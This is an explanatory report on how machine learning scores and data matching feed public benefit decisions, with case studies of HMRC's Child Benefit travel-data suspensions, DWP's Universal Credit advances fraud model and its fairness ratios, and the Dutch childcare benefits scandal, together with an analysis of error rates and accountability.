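# Oversight and error accountability for machine learning in public-sector decisions

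## How a model's score becomes a public decision

Government agencies have more claims, permits and payments than their staff can check, and many now use machine learning to choose which ones an official should look at. A machine learning model is a program that scores or sorts cases using a rule derived from past data, rather than one written by a person. Benefit offices use these models to pick claims for fraud checks. Other public bodies use them to watch their own staff for insider threats, to decide which sites to inspect for pollution, and to sort the scientific studies behind a regulation.

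Benefits agencies usually use models to save money. The National Audit Office, which audits British government spending for Parliament, estimated in *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025) that fraud and error cost taxpayers between £55 billion and £81 billion in 2023–24. Its US counterpart, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), estimated in *Fraud and Improper Payments* (2025) that the federal government loses $233 billion to $521 billion a year to fraud.

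In many of these uses, the model only produces a score. Officials act on the score, and eventually a person or company receives a letter. An error can enter at any step, and the official who signs the letter may have had no part in the step where it arose. This makes oversight hard, and it often makes it difficult to establish quickly who is accountable.

### Models, rules and matches

People use "algorithm" for several different things. A rule-based system, such as a program that calculates a weekly payment from a formula in an Act of Parliament, applies rules that people wrote, even when it runs automatically. Data matching compares records in different databases to find discrepancies, such as a pension still going to someone on the death register. In *Fraud and Improper Payments* (2026), GAO asks Congress to consider permanently requiring the Social Security Administration to share its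 full death data with Do Not Pay, a federal system for that sort of check. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter from an inquiry into AI, points out that automated decisions are older than AI and range from simple formulas to machine learning.

Written rules, data matches and trained models need different checks when something goes wrong. A lawyer can read a written rule and say whether it is lawful. For a data match, reviewers can check whether the records are right and whether the discrepancy means what officials think it means. A trained model is a large set of fitted numbers with no written rule to read, so the practical test is how often its scores are misleading and for which people.

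Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had deployed only one machine learning model, and had four others in development and testing, when the National Audit Office published *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). Some well-known scandals over automated decisions involved no machine learning. Australia's Robodebt, for example, calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income.

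The British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), which also pays Child Benefit, provides a recent case to consider alongside Robodebt. In 2025 it set out to find claimants who had moved abroad. The Home Office matched airline passenger data against the claimant list and returned the names of people who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 of them. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), reported in a letter to the House of Commons Treasury Committee that about 14,400 of the 23,700 cases since closed involved people who were entitled to the money. HMRC said that its staff, not an automated process, made each decision to suspend. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) traces the exercise step by step, and most of the steps after the match could also have followed a model's score.

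### One claim, from record to appeal

In an invented example, Maria Lowe cleans offices part-time and receives help with her rent from an agency. The agency has ten years of old claims, each with some facts (income, household, changes of address) and a label that records whether investigators found an overpayment. Training adjusts the model's numbers until its scores for the old claims fit their labels as closely as possible.

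Errors can start in the data. Maria's employer once reported two months' wages in a single month, so her income appeared to double. GAO warned in 2025 testimony that AI tools against fraud need error-free data, which some agencies struggle to supply. Officials knew beforehand that HMRC's travel data had a flaw of this kind. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so a family that cancelled its holiday could appear to have left the country.

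The labels are a worse problem because they reflect whom investigators suspected, yet can be mistaken for the truth. Nobody knows which old claims contained an overpayment, since the agency has only what its investigators found in the claims they chose to open. Researchers call these selective labels, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists child welfare assessment, policing and financial auditing among the fields that have them. If Maria's agency spent years investigating cleaners and seldom looked at shopkeepers, its archive will hold many findings against cleaners, and the model will give cleaners high scores.

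*Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models* (2020) describes a welfare-fraud model built on such labels. People counted as unlawful recipients if a municipality had reclaimed benefits from them, and everyone else counted as lawful, including people nobody had checked. The paper also warns of leakage, where the input data include information that reveals the outcome the model is meant to predict. A finding of fraud stops the benefit, which lowers the person's income, so a model trained on the later income figure would use a consequence of the finding to predict fraud.

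Once trained, the model turns Maria's current claim into a risk score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.62 means a 62% chance that she has been overpaid only if somebody has tested the scores against outcomes and found that they match the actual rates of overpayment. Even then, the percentage would describe claims that resemble hers and would not be evidence about what she did.

The agency next needs a threshold, the score above which it flags a claim. In principle the threshold reflects how much error the agency will tolerate, but in practice staffing may determine it. *Aequitas* (2018), which presents a toolkit for auditing models, describes the usual practice in public policy as ranking everyone by score and acting on a fixed number from the top, often with a human expert involved. Under this arrangement, an agency that hires more investigators will go further down the list and start sending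 letters to people whose circumstances have not changed.

Maria's score is above the threshold, so her file goes to an official as a referral. The official could catch the doubled wages at this point, but that takes time and some knowledge of payroll records, and a reviewer with forty files to clear before the weekend has little time. HMRC's experience shows how much this check can matter. In its 2024 pilot, experienced staff looked up each matched claimant in the payroll tax system and removed 12% of the matches, before anyone lost a payment, because they found evidence of continuing work in Britain. Those staff were not available for the 2025 rollout, so HMRC used temporary workers, judged the payroll check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. That autumn it brought back a simplified version, which cleared 22% of all the matches, but those families had already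 lost their payments.

The next steps are the decision and the notice telling Maria about it, and their order matters a great deal to her. HMRC suspended payment when it opened an enquiry and asked for evidence afterwards. Claimants who had travelled to European Economic Area countries got a 14-page letter with over 70 questions. HMRC treated those who did not reply as ineligible and ended their benefit. For the second rollout, from March 2026, HMRC gave claimants a month to show they qualified before it stopped any payments.

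Maria can appeal, though British benefit claimants generally have to ask the agency to review its decision first, a stage called mandatory reconsideration. At either stage she needs to know what to rebut, and a letter that mentions only "information we hold" will not help her find her employer's payroll mistake. If she wins, someone should also correct her label in the agency's archive. Otherwise the next model will be trained on her case as a confirmed overpayment.

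### Counting the errors

Suppose Maria's agency has 10,000 claims, 500 of which contain an overpayment. The base rate, the share of all claims that contain an overpayment, is 5%. A false positive is a claim the agency flags that has no overpayment, and a false negative is a claim with an overpayment that the agency doesn't flag. Recall is the share of the 500 overpaid claims that the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged claims that contain an overpayment. The figures below are invented, but the pattern they show is general.

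| Threshold | Wrong claims flagged | False positives | False negatives | Sound claims left alone | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 450 | 1,900 | 50 | 7,600 | 90% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 350 | 475 | 150 | 9,025 | 70% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 200 | 95 | 300 | 9,405 | 40% | 68% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches another 100 overpayments and sends 1,425 more people with sound claims to an investigator. Raising it to 0.8 instead spares 380 such people, including Maria, whose score is 0.62, but misses another 150 overpayments. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other; reducing both takes better records or a better model. Overall accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a threshold, because a program that flagged nobody would classify 95% of the claims correctly.

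Precision follows from three quantities. Write π for the base rate, r for recall, and f for the false-positive rate, meaning the share of sound claims that the model flags. Out of N claims, πN are wrong and the model flags rπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are sound, and it flags f(1 − π)N of those. Dividing the wrong claims flagged by all the claims flagged, N cancels:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

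In the middle row, r is 0.7, f is 0.05 and π is 0.05, so precision is 0.035 / 0.0825, or 42%. If overpayment were ten times rarer, with π at 0.005, and r and f stayed the same, precision would drop below 7%, and about fourteen of every fifteen flagged people would have done nothing wrong. Insider threats among government staff are even rarer than that.

Agencies often do not know their base rate, the share of claims that are wrong. The official overpayment figures, 2.0% for Child Benefit in 2024–25 and 3.3% across the Department for Work and Pensions' benefits, measure the share of spending that was overpaid instead.

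Precision is easier to measure, but it takes some care. HMRC found that 61% of the claims it opened in its pilot were ineligible and took this as support for suspending payments at once, but it also means that about four in ten of the people it suspended were entitled. The National Audit Office also counted the matches that the payroll check removed, and put the rate at 54% for the pilot and 38% for the first rollout. HMRC thinks the rate dropped because people could confirm their eligibility by telephone. That may be part of the reason, since it lowered the standard of proof. Timing also distorts the figure. In the table attached to Marks's letter, the ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8% in December 2025 to 41% two months later, because the eligible claims closed first. It fell to 39% by July, in figures that include reconsidered cases. Some of that 39% may be entitled people who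 never answered the letter HMRC sent them.

An average can also hide a group for whom the method barely works. HMRC investigated 826 claimants in Northern Ireland and 744 were eligible, so the method's precision there was about 10%. Many people there fly out of Belfast but return through Dublin and across the land border, where no airline records them. There is a separate dispute over whether error rates should be equal between groups, and which rates.

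False negatives are the hardest errors to see, because nobody opens the files that the model doesn't flag. An agency can estimate how many there are with a control sample, a set of claims picked at random and checked whatever their score. At the 0.5 threshold, Maria's agency leaves 9,175 claims alone, of which 150 are wrong. Checking a random 1,000 of the 9,175 should turn up about 16 wrong claims, from which the agency can estimate the total. HMRC's pilot began with a random sample of 200,000 claimants, but HMRC opened enquiries only on those who matched the travel data, so it could measure how often a match was right but not how many emigrants the matching missed.

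### Who answers, and to whom

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Bovens defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information does not meet this definition, because no particular body has to examine it. Someone in Maria's position would also want the actor to have a duty to put the decision right. Bovens mentions redress only as something a forum such as an ombudsman may secure, but in benefit cases it should be treated as a separate part of accountability. Accountability for a model's errors then has three parts: explaining the decision, correcting it if it is wrong, and bearing the consequences.

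An agency can do well on one part of accountability and badly on another. HMRC corrected many of its errors fairly quickly, automatically reinstating 5,327 payments by mid-November 2025, and explained itself to the Treasury Committee the same month. But the consequences were slight. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, roughly £63 each. When discussing claimants' experience, HMRC pointed to the low level of complaints and compensation. But claimants had to show loss or distress to get compensation, so the total is a poor measure of the harm.

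Bovens calls the difficulty of working out who must account for a decision the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the agency liable as a body, which saves it from tracing individuals. It can hold a minister or agency head responsible for everyone below them. Or it can judge each official by what they did, which Bovens considers the fairest approach to punishment. In HMRC's case, judging individuals would mean looking at the operations, policy and analytical staff who agreed at a workshop in May 2025 to drop the early payroll check. HMRC told the National Audit Office that these staff had felt empowered to make the decision at their own level. HMRC had appointed no single senior owner for the exercise, and no governance body was responsible for approving the change.

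Using a contractor adds another party that could be liable for errors, and witnesses to the Parliament of Australia disagreed about where liability should fall. The Law Council of Australia wanted product law to apply, so that whoever sells a system must show it is fit for its purpose. Joseph Longo, who chaired the country's securities regulator, preferred to hold the business using the system responsible because he considered it best placed to judge the risks in its own setting. He was talking about companies, but the argument is if anything stronger for a public agency, which controls the threshold, the review and the letter. However, the contractor may be the only one who knows how the model was trained, which weakens the argument.

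There are also many accountability forums. Internal reviewers and auditors can read files that outsiders never see. Regulators enforce particular statutes, such as data protection law. Legislatures can summon the people in charge and may examine a whole field, as the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee did in *Government use of data analytics on error and fraud* (2026). Courts apply the most detailed standards, but only when someone brings a case. The press has no formal powers, and it often reports problems early.

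A process can have many overseers and still have a step that none of them checks. A cross-government board had approved HMRC's use of the travel data, but its remit covered data sharing, not what HMRC did with the results, and HMRC did not tell it about the missing payroll check. HMRC recorded no increase in Child Benefit complaints, but telephone calls from claimants affected by the exercise rose from about 400 in the week of 22 September 2025 to 3,200 in the week of 27 October. Newspapers and the Treasury Committee were raising concerns from mid-October. HMRC's internal auditors reported in December, and the National Audit Office reported in June 2026. According to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, the National Audit Office's inquiry followed a series of articles in that outlet and the Guardian.

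## Universal Credit advances: a fraud model in Britain's benefits system

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a trained model to check requests for Universal Credit advances, whereas HMRC's travel check only compared two sets of records. Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants who can't cover their bills while they wait for their first payment can ask for an advance, which they later repay. The model scores these requests for risk of fraud before the DWP pays out any money. The DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment published that July, reports 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion in total, or roughly £570 each.

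DWP once paid an advance only after staff had verified the claimant's circumstances at an appointment. Online applications proved easy to abuse. In 2020 the National Audit Office put suspected fraud at 100,000 claims over 18 months, worth £98 million to £147 million (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). DWP first tried a model in 2021–22 and deployed it in May 2022, according to the auditors in Civil Service World's *Fraud and error*.

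### From request to payment

The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, describes the tool as a supervised binary classifier, meaning that it learned from past cases whose outcomes DWP had recorded and sorts requests into two groups, high risk and the rest. When someone asks for an advance, the Universal Credit system sends the details of their claim to the model, which returns a probability that the request is fraudulent. An official reviews the available information on each high-risk request and approves or declines it. A request that no fraud control flags is typically paid the same day.

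The training data have the weakness described earlier for Maria's agency. DWP trained the model on the outcomes of earlier advances, and UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* mentions past fraud referrals among the data. The data therefore probably record any fraud that staff missed as a legitimate claim.

Several of the safeguards concern what the official knows. DWP does not show the official a risk score or reveal that a model made the referral. It also mixes in control cases, which include requests the model rated low risk. Someone who knew that every file in the queue had scored highly might go looking for reasons to refuse, and the control cases make that assumption unsafe. How unsafe depends on the mix, for which neither document gives a figure. If nineteen files in every twenty were high risk, an experienced official would probably still expect to find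 fraud. Hiding the score also does nothing about prejudices the official already has, because the official still sees the claimant's details. (Experiments on how reviewers behave come later.)

Not telling officials that a model picked a case also disadvantages claimants, because the officials can't pass that information on. The Department for Work and Pensions says claimants can appeal a payment decision in the standard way, with no separate process for the model. They can also ask for another advance, and a refusal doesn't determine whether they qualify for Universal Credit itself.

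When the model flags a claimant and an official then approves the advance, the median delay is one day. That harm is modest, although the median does not show how long the slowest cases took. A wrong refusal is much more serious, because the claimant has just said that they need money for bills. The fairness assessment does not estimate how many refusals were wrong.

### Two ratios for each group

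For the fairness assessment, DWP's analysts took the requests that the model scored between April 2024 and March 2025, keeping one at random for anyone who had made several. They calculated two ratios for each group of claimants. The referral ratio is the share of the group's requests that the model flagged, divided by the same share for a comparison group, which is the group with the most requests. The correct-referral ratio makes the same comparison for the model's precision, the share of flagged requests that an official went on to refuse.

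DWP calls a difference between two groups "notable" if the ratio of their rates is below 0.80 or above 1.25. These limits come from the four-fifths rule, under which one group's rate should be at least four-fifths of the other's. The upper limit is 1 divided by 0.8. DWP also tests whether a difference is statistically significant, meaning too large to attribute to chance.

To decide whether a notable ratio is unfair, DWP checks whether the two ratios point the same way. If the model flags a group more often and officials also refuse more of the group's flagged requests, DWP concludes that there was more fraud among those claims and the model found it. DWP adds, reasonably, that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a lot of fraud in claims that give the applicant's age as 20 would not show that 20-year-olds are dishonest.

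The ratios don't show how many people the model flags wrongly, because DWP did not publish the underlying rates. The last column of the table therefore uses invented rates. If the model flags 1% of requests from each comparison group and 30% of those referrals are correct, it makes 7 wrong referrals for every 1,000 requests.

| Group | Comparison group | Referral ratio | Correct-referral ratio | Wrong referrals per 1,000 requests (invented base) |
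|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 11 |
| Aged 25–34 | 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 7 |
| Aged 45–54 | 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 10 |
| Aged 55–65 | 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 23 |
| Aged 66 and over | 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 458 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 16 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 8 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 3 |

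The figure of 49.24 for people aged 66 and over should carry little weight, because they made up 0.1% of the requests and can be on Universal Credit only through a partner or because DWP moved them from tax credits, an older benefit. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is better evidence of a fault. The model flagged them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but officials refused their flagged requests only 0.58 times as often. DWP accepted that for some age groups the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect".

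Nationality is harder to judge. On the invented figures, the model flags 10 of every 1,000 requests from UK nationals, and 7 of those are wrong. For non-UK nationals it flags 22.7, of which 29.1% are right, leaving about 16 wrong. The gap hardly depends on the numbers chosen. Write R for the referral ratio, C for the correct-referral ratio and p for precision in the comparison group. The ratio between the two groups' wrong referrals is then:

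R(1 − Cp) / (1 − p)

With R at 2.27 and C at 0.97, this comes to between 2.28 and 2.37 for any p from 10% to 60%. If officials judged the flagged cases correctly, a request from a non-UK national was therefore more than twice as likely to end in a mistaken referral as one from a UK national. Yet referrals were about as likely to be correct for both groups, since 0.97 is not significantly different from 1. The model therefore passes a fairness test based on equal precision but fails one that compares rates of wrong referrals. Tests of welfare models elsewhere in Europe have found the same conflict. DWP counted the nationality result among those that called for retraining.

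DWP's test can also pass a group that fares badly, because it checks only whether two ratios point the same way, not how far apart they are. The results for couples counted as "good" because both ratios were below 1. But the model flagged couples almost as often as single people (a ratio of 0.83), while officials refused their flagged requests only about a quarter as often (0.24). On the invented figures, couples end up with slightly more wrong referrals than single claimants, despite far less fraud among those referred.

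### What counts as correct, and who was left out

All these results depend on DWP's definition of a correct referral, which is one where the official refused to pay. No court or tribunal has to confirm that there was fraud, and the definition doesn't account for refusals that were later overturned. If officials were harsher with foreign claimants' documents, they would refuse more of their requests, and the model would look more precise for that group than it was. The published figures therefore can't show whether the 0.97 reflects a model that is equally reliable for both groups or a less reliable one whose mistakes officials repeated.

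DWP could test only one of the nine characteristics protected by the Equality Act 2010, which is age, because it knows people's dates of birth. For the others, including race, sex, disability and religion, it relies on an optional questionnaire. DWP uses the answers only if at least 70% of people respond, and too few of those flagged by the model had done so. The threshold is sensible because the people who answer may differ from those who don't, but it leaves DWP with no statistical basis for reassurance about race or sex. Its overall finding of "minimal concerns" therefore has to rest largely on the human review.

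DWP also warns against treating its other categories as stand-ins for protected characteristics. A couple on a joint claim may not be married, and a reported illness may not amount to a disability. Its third warning, that nationality is not a protected characteristic, is doubtful because section 9 of the Act defines race to include nationality.

Amnesty International argued in evidence to MPs, quoted by Trendall, that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". That is too strong if it means no test is possible. DWP could survey a random sample of flagged claimants, or ask officials to review cases that differ only in the applicant's name. Either would take money and effort, and the second would test the officials more than the model.

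### How much fraud the model finds

DWP's main argument for keeping the model is that it works. The fairness assessment says that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a control sample. To build the sample, DWP combines random selections of low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". It then compares the share of fraud that officials find among high-risk requests with the share they find in the sample.

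If "equal proportions" means half and half, with no further adjustment, a figure of 2.9 is impossible. Suppose officials refuse a share h of high-risk requests and a share l of low-risk ones. The refusal rate in the mixed sample is (h + l)/2, so the model's advantage is:

h ÷ (h + l)/2 = 2h / (h + l)

Even if officials never refused a low-risk request, the answer would be 2.

The phrase may instead mean that DWP sends officials the same share of high-risk and low-risk requests, such as one in fifty of each. The sample would then have the same mix as all requests, and 2.9 would be possible. A half-and-half sample could also produce 2.9 if DWP weighted the results to restore the true mix. Under either design, the comparison is with picking requests at random, which is how DWP presents it. DWP could also get 2.9 by comparing high-risk requests with the low-risk half alone, but that would be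 a different and less impressive claim. The assessment does not specify which method DWP used.

Suppose 2.9 really is the gain over picking at random. It is then possible to estimate how much fraud the model catches. The gain is precision divided by the base rate, and it follows that:

recall = gain × share of requests flagged

The Department for Work and Pensions withholds information on how widely it uses the model, but the table of age results limits the share of requests the model could have flagged. The model can't have flagged more than 100% of requests from people aged 66 and over, and their rate was 49.24 times that of people aged 35 to 44, so the rate for the younger group was at most about 2%. That group is the largest, and no other sizeable age group had a ratio above 2.80, so the model flagged at most about 4% of all requests. Multiplying that share by 2.9 gives a recall below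 12%. If the model flagged 1% of requests, recall would be about 3%.

These figures rely on DWP's definition of fraud, and other controls may stop some of the requests that the model doesn't flag. Still, a model that flags few enough cases can be three times better than chance and miss nearly all fraud. DWP uses the control sample partly to monitor false negatives, but the assessment has no figure for them.

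The savings are also small. Sir Peter Schofield, then DWP's most senior official, wrote to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee in December 2025 that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years (Schofield 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). The savings came from about 7,000 requests that staff refused after the model flagged them, which is at most about £700 per refusal. The National Audit Office put the savings from all DWP's work against fraud at £4.5 billion between April 2022 and March 2025, so the model accounts for roughly a tenth of 1% of the total.

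It is unclear whether the tool pays for itself. DWP didn't answer when Trendall's sister publication asked if the savings had exceeded the cost. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told the same publication that the figures raised questions about whether the tool was proportionate.

DWP replies that the model is one of a wider set of controls that have together prevented much more fraud. According to the fairness assessment, the model "contributed to more than halving" the problem. Schofield's letter gives only weak support for that claim. DWP estimated fraud on advances at £20 million to £85 million in 2021–22 and at £0 to £60 million in 2024–25. The two ranges overlap so much that fraud could have stayed level or even risen. The auditors' original estimate was higher, but it covered 18 months and used a narrower definition. DWP infers its figures from wider fraud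 statistics because, as Schofield told MPs, it has no formal programme of random checks on advances. The model's control sample might provide such checks. If the sample were large enough and DWP weighted it properly, it would give a direct estimate of how many scored requests officials would refuse.

### Six years of partial disclosure

Most of these figures became public only after outsiders pressed for them. In an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, DWP refused to publish its trial results, saying that fraudsters could use them. The Public Accounts Committee later concluded that DWP had not done enough to understand the impact of machine learning. According to the Public Law Project, whose evidence the committee used, DWP admitted that its pilot "did not work very well at first" and promised to publish its analyses of bias.

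The same charity nevertheless obtained an analysis from February 2024 through a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP had redacted so much that readers couldn't tell which age groups fared worst, or whether disabled people were more or less likely to be flagged. DWP said it had no immediate concerns, because a person always makes the decision. The fuller assessment of July 2025 answered some of these questions, showing that disabled people, or at least those who reported an illness, were flagged less often.

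The transparency record of December 2025 added less. It names the head of DWP's Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service as the senior owner, whereas HMRC could not name one for its travel check, and it confirms that no contractor is involved. But DWP withheld 17 fields under an exemption meant to protect the prevention and detection of crime. Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, since a fraudster who knew which claim details raised a score could change them. It is harder to see how the model's version number or the number of requests it scores would help a fraudster. Trendall also reports Selman's objection that people can complain about a refused freedom of information request but have no such route for a redacted transparency record.

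In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch says that DWP went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret and now withholds information it used to disclose. The group wants DWP to pause any model with unexplained disparities. A pause would mean either checking more people at random or letting more fraud through, but the advances model saves so little that these drawbacks would be small.

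One official body, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), has sided with DWP. It oversees the rights that European citizens in Britain kept after Brexit, and it looked into whether the model discriminated against them. It closed the matter in August 2026 with no further action, according to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). DWP had shown IMA staff classified information, partly during a site visit, which satisfied them that neither nationality nor anything similar was a risk factor in the model. This is useful evidence that nobody outside could have obtained. But the ratio of 2.27 still needs an explanation, because a model can flag foreign nationals more often without using nationality if other details of their claims differ.

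DWP promised in July 2025 to retrain the model and measure the disparities again. In April 2026 Trendall reported that details of the retraining would appear in an "effectiveness assessment" later that year. DWP wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about that assessment on 10 July 2026, and the committee published the letter on 3 September (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026).

### A model for choosing whom to review

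DWP is also testing machine learning on a much larger group. Under Targeted Case Review, staff check existing Universal Credit claims by asking people for documents to show that their payments are right. By March 2025, about 6,000 staff, some of them from contractors, had reviewed 1.15 million claims and saved an estimated £581 million, according to Civil Service World. That is about £500 a review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* gives a more recent DWP figure of £1.7 billion for the programme's total savings and reports that DWP is now testing a model to help choose which claims to review.

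There is a fair case for using a model to choose which claims to review. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21% of reviews turn up a payment error, so out of a million reviews, 790,000 would go to people whose payments were correct. If a model doubled the success rate, DWP could find the same number of errors with half as many reviews, and 500,000 fewer of those people would have to send in their papers. But DWP could also keep the number of reviews the same and look for larger savings, in which case far fewer people with correct payments would be spared a review.

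A mistaken referral would probably harm the claimant more here than with an advance, because people asked to respond to a review are already living on the benefit. One man told Big Brother Watch that the requests for evidence had put him under serious "psychological strain". Researchers quoted by IBTimes UK worry that the new model will repeat the disparities of earlier ones. Dame Sarah Healey, Schofield's successor, says that the trial operates under existing safeguards and equality standards and that DWP would consider alternatives if the model performed badly. DWP also says that staff will make every decision and that some selection criteria must stay confidential.

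The reviews give DWP an opportunity it lacked with advances, because it already has the results of more than a million full checks. Those results could make better training labels than old fraud referrals, depending on how DWP chose the claims it checked. If it reviewed a random sample alongside the model's choices, it could publish precision, recall and wrong referrals for each group from the start. The data on protected characteristics would still depend on who fills in the questionnaire.

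### Child Benefit and the order of checks

The advances model flags some groups far too often, but the best-documented harm to British claimants in these cases came from HMRC's simpler matching of travel records. Polish Express, a Polish-language news outlet, relays a Guardian count in which HMRC had wrongly stopped payments to 17,048 of 23,794 parents. A little over 1,100 were ineligible, and more than 5,500 cases remained open. HMRC's chief executive gave MPs a lower figure of about 14,400 later, when nearly all the cases had closed.

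The later figure is better to use, but the difference is odd because closing the open cases could only have added to the number of entitled parents. Either HMRC must have changed some of its findings, or the two counts must use different definitions of "entitled". In both counts, well over half of the parents whose payments were suspended were entitled to the money.

The family cases reported by the Guardian show that travel records are weak evidence. One parent never boarded the plane because their child had an epileptic seizure at check-in. Another had gone abroad to collect a husband's remains, and the records didn't show the return journey. A short conversation with either parent could have resolved the case. HMRC expected the scheme to save £350 million over five years.

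An official checks the case before DWP refuses an advance, so most of the model's mistakes should cause only a short delay. HMRC suspended Child Benefit first and checked afterwards, so each mistake took away a payment that a family already relied on. The order also affects whether anyone notices the mistakes. Thousands of parents telephoned HMRC when their Child Benefit stopped, and newspapers soon reported it. Someone whose advance arrives a day late has little reason to complain and no way of knowing that a model was involved, so these errors come to light only if DWP measures them and publishes the results.

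## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly reclaimed childcare benefit from tens of thousands of parents, in some cases tens of thousands of euros each, and treated many of them as fraudsters. The parents waited years for anyone to take these errors seriously, whereas newspapers reported HMRC's Child Benefit mistakes within weeks.

Childcare benefit covers part of the fees for registered childcare. Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits division, paid it in advance and checked claims afterwards, so parents whose claims turned out to be wrong had usually spent the money already. In 2013 the Dutch public learned that a criminal gang had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. Politicians wanted tougher checks, and that year Toeslagen began using a machine learning model to choose which claims to check.

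By March 2026 the government had recognised more than 43,000 parents as victims, out of about 69,000 who had applied. These figures, which exclude the parents' children, come from the central government's announcement *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (Rijksoverheid, 2026).

Amnesty International called its 2021 report on the scandal *Xenophobic Machines*. The model gave people higher risk scores for not being Dutch, but it probably caused only a small part of the harm.

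### What the model learned

The best evidence on the model comes from two official documents. The first is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, an investigation published in July 2020 by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The second is *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën), a November 2021 letter in which Alexandra van Huffelen, the junior finance minister, described the model to parliament.

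Toeslagen staff trained the first version on claims that officials had checked by hand and found correct or incorrect. The model compared these claims on several dozen indicators, including income, benefit debts, the number of children and the distance between home and childcare. The more clearly an indicator separated incorrect claims from correct ones, the more weight it received. For example, a small parental contribution to the fees often raised the score substantially.

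Each month, before Toeslagen made its payments, the model gave every draft award a score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% were below 0.2. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, officials received the 100 childcare claims with the highest scores. Toeslagen described the rule slightly differently, saying that officials received every claim that scored above 0.8, plus those with the next highest scores. Van Huffelen wrote that the number of claims they received depended on how many staff were available.

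One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, alone or alongside another. A "no" raised the risk score, although the director of Toeslagen said this answer could never produce a high score by itself. The tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013. The regulator could confirm its use only from March 2016 onward, because Toeslagen had not documented earlier training of the model.

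Van Huffelen said nationality was included because of the Bulgarian fraud and because staff had found more errors in claims from people without Dutch nationality, who sometimes struggled with the application. A claim labelled "incorrect" could be a fraud or an honest mistake, so the model was partly learning who found the form difficult. Toeslagen then subjected those people to an enforcement check, although many of them needed help with the form.

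Toeslagen also trained the model on the results of its own referrals, which risks reinforcing patterns the model has already learned. It added some randomly chosen claims, which should have reduced that risk. As the model received more examples of correct claims from foreign nationals, the nationality indicator lost weight. Toeslagen removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. Retraining eventually corrected the model, but by then foreign applicants had faced a higher chance of a check for some five years.

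An analysis of the 1,000 highest scores found that they overrepresented people who lived in cities, lacked Dutch nationality, had a family income below €20,000, or were single. Van Huffelen attributed part of this to the benefit's design, since people on low incomes receive the largest payments, but she could not rule out bias. To determine whether there was bias, Toeslagen would have needed to compare how often its referrals were correct in each group, as DWP later did for advances.

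### From a high score to a debt

A high score delayed the award while an official checked the claim. New applicants sometimes waited several months for their first payment. Existing claimants kept receiving their old amount while they waited for a decision on any increase they had requested. The official saw neither the score nor the reason for the referral. If something looked wrong, the official asked the parent for documents. Van Huffelen acknowledged that Toeslagen wrongly cut the benefit when parents did not send the documents or when it failed to record them properly.

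Like the DWP staff who review advances, the Dutch officials could not tell parents what had aroused suspicion. In 2020, Toeslagen designed a replacement system that used fixed indicators, such as a rent that changed three times in quick succession. Officials knew why the new system had picked a claim and told the claimant. Toeslagen chose not to reuse the old training examples, and tried the system on 500 rent benefit claims in 2021.

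A check could be disastrous for parents mainly because of how Toeslagen applied the law on repayment. Suppose a year of childcare costs €13,000, the benefit covers €12,000, and the parent can prove paying only €900 of the remaining €1,000. Under a proportionate rule, Toeslagen would reclaim about €92, the share of the benefit that relates to the unproven €100. But Toeslagen read the law as all-or-nothing, so it could reclaim the full €12,000.

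*Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, an article on the opinionated news site Dagelijkse Standaard, shows how such debts grew. Toeslagen reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 from one mother over eight benefit years. Part of that was justified. Toeslagen took money from her housing and healthcare benefits to cover the debt, and in 2017 it began taking part of her wages, leaving her €1,359 a month from gross pay of about €3,718.

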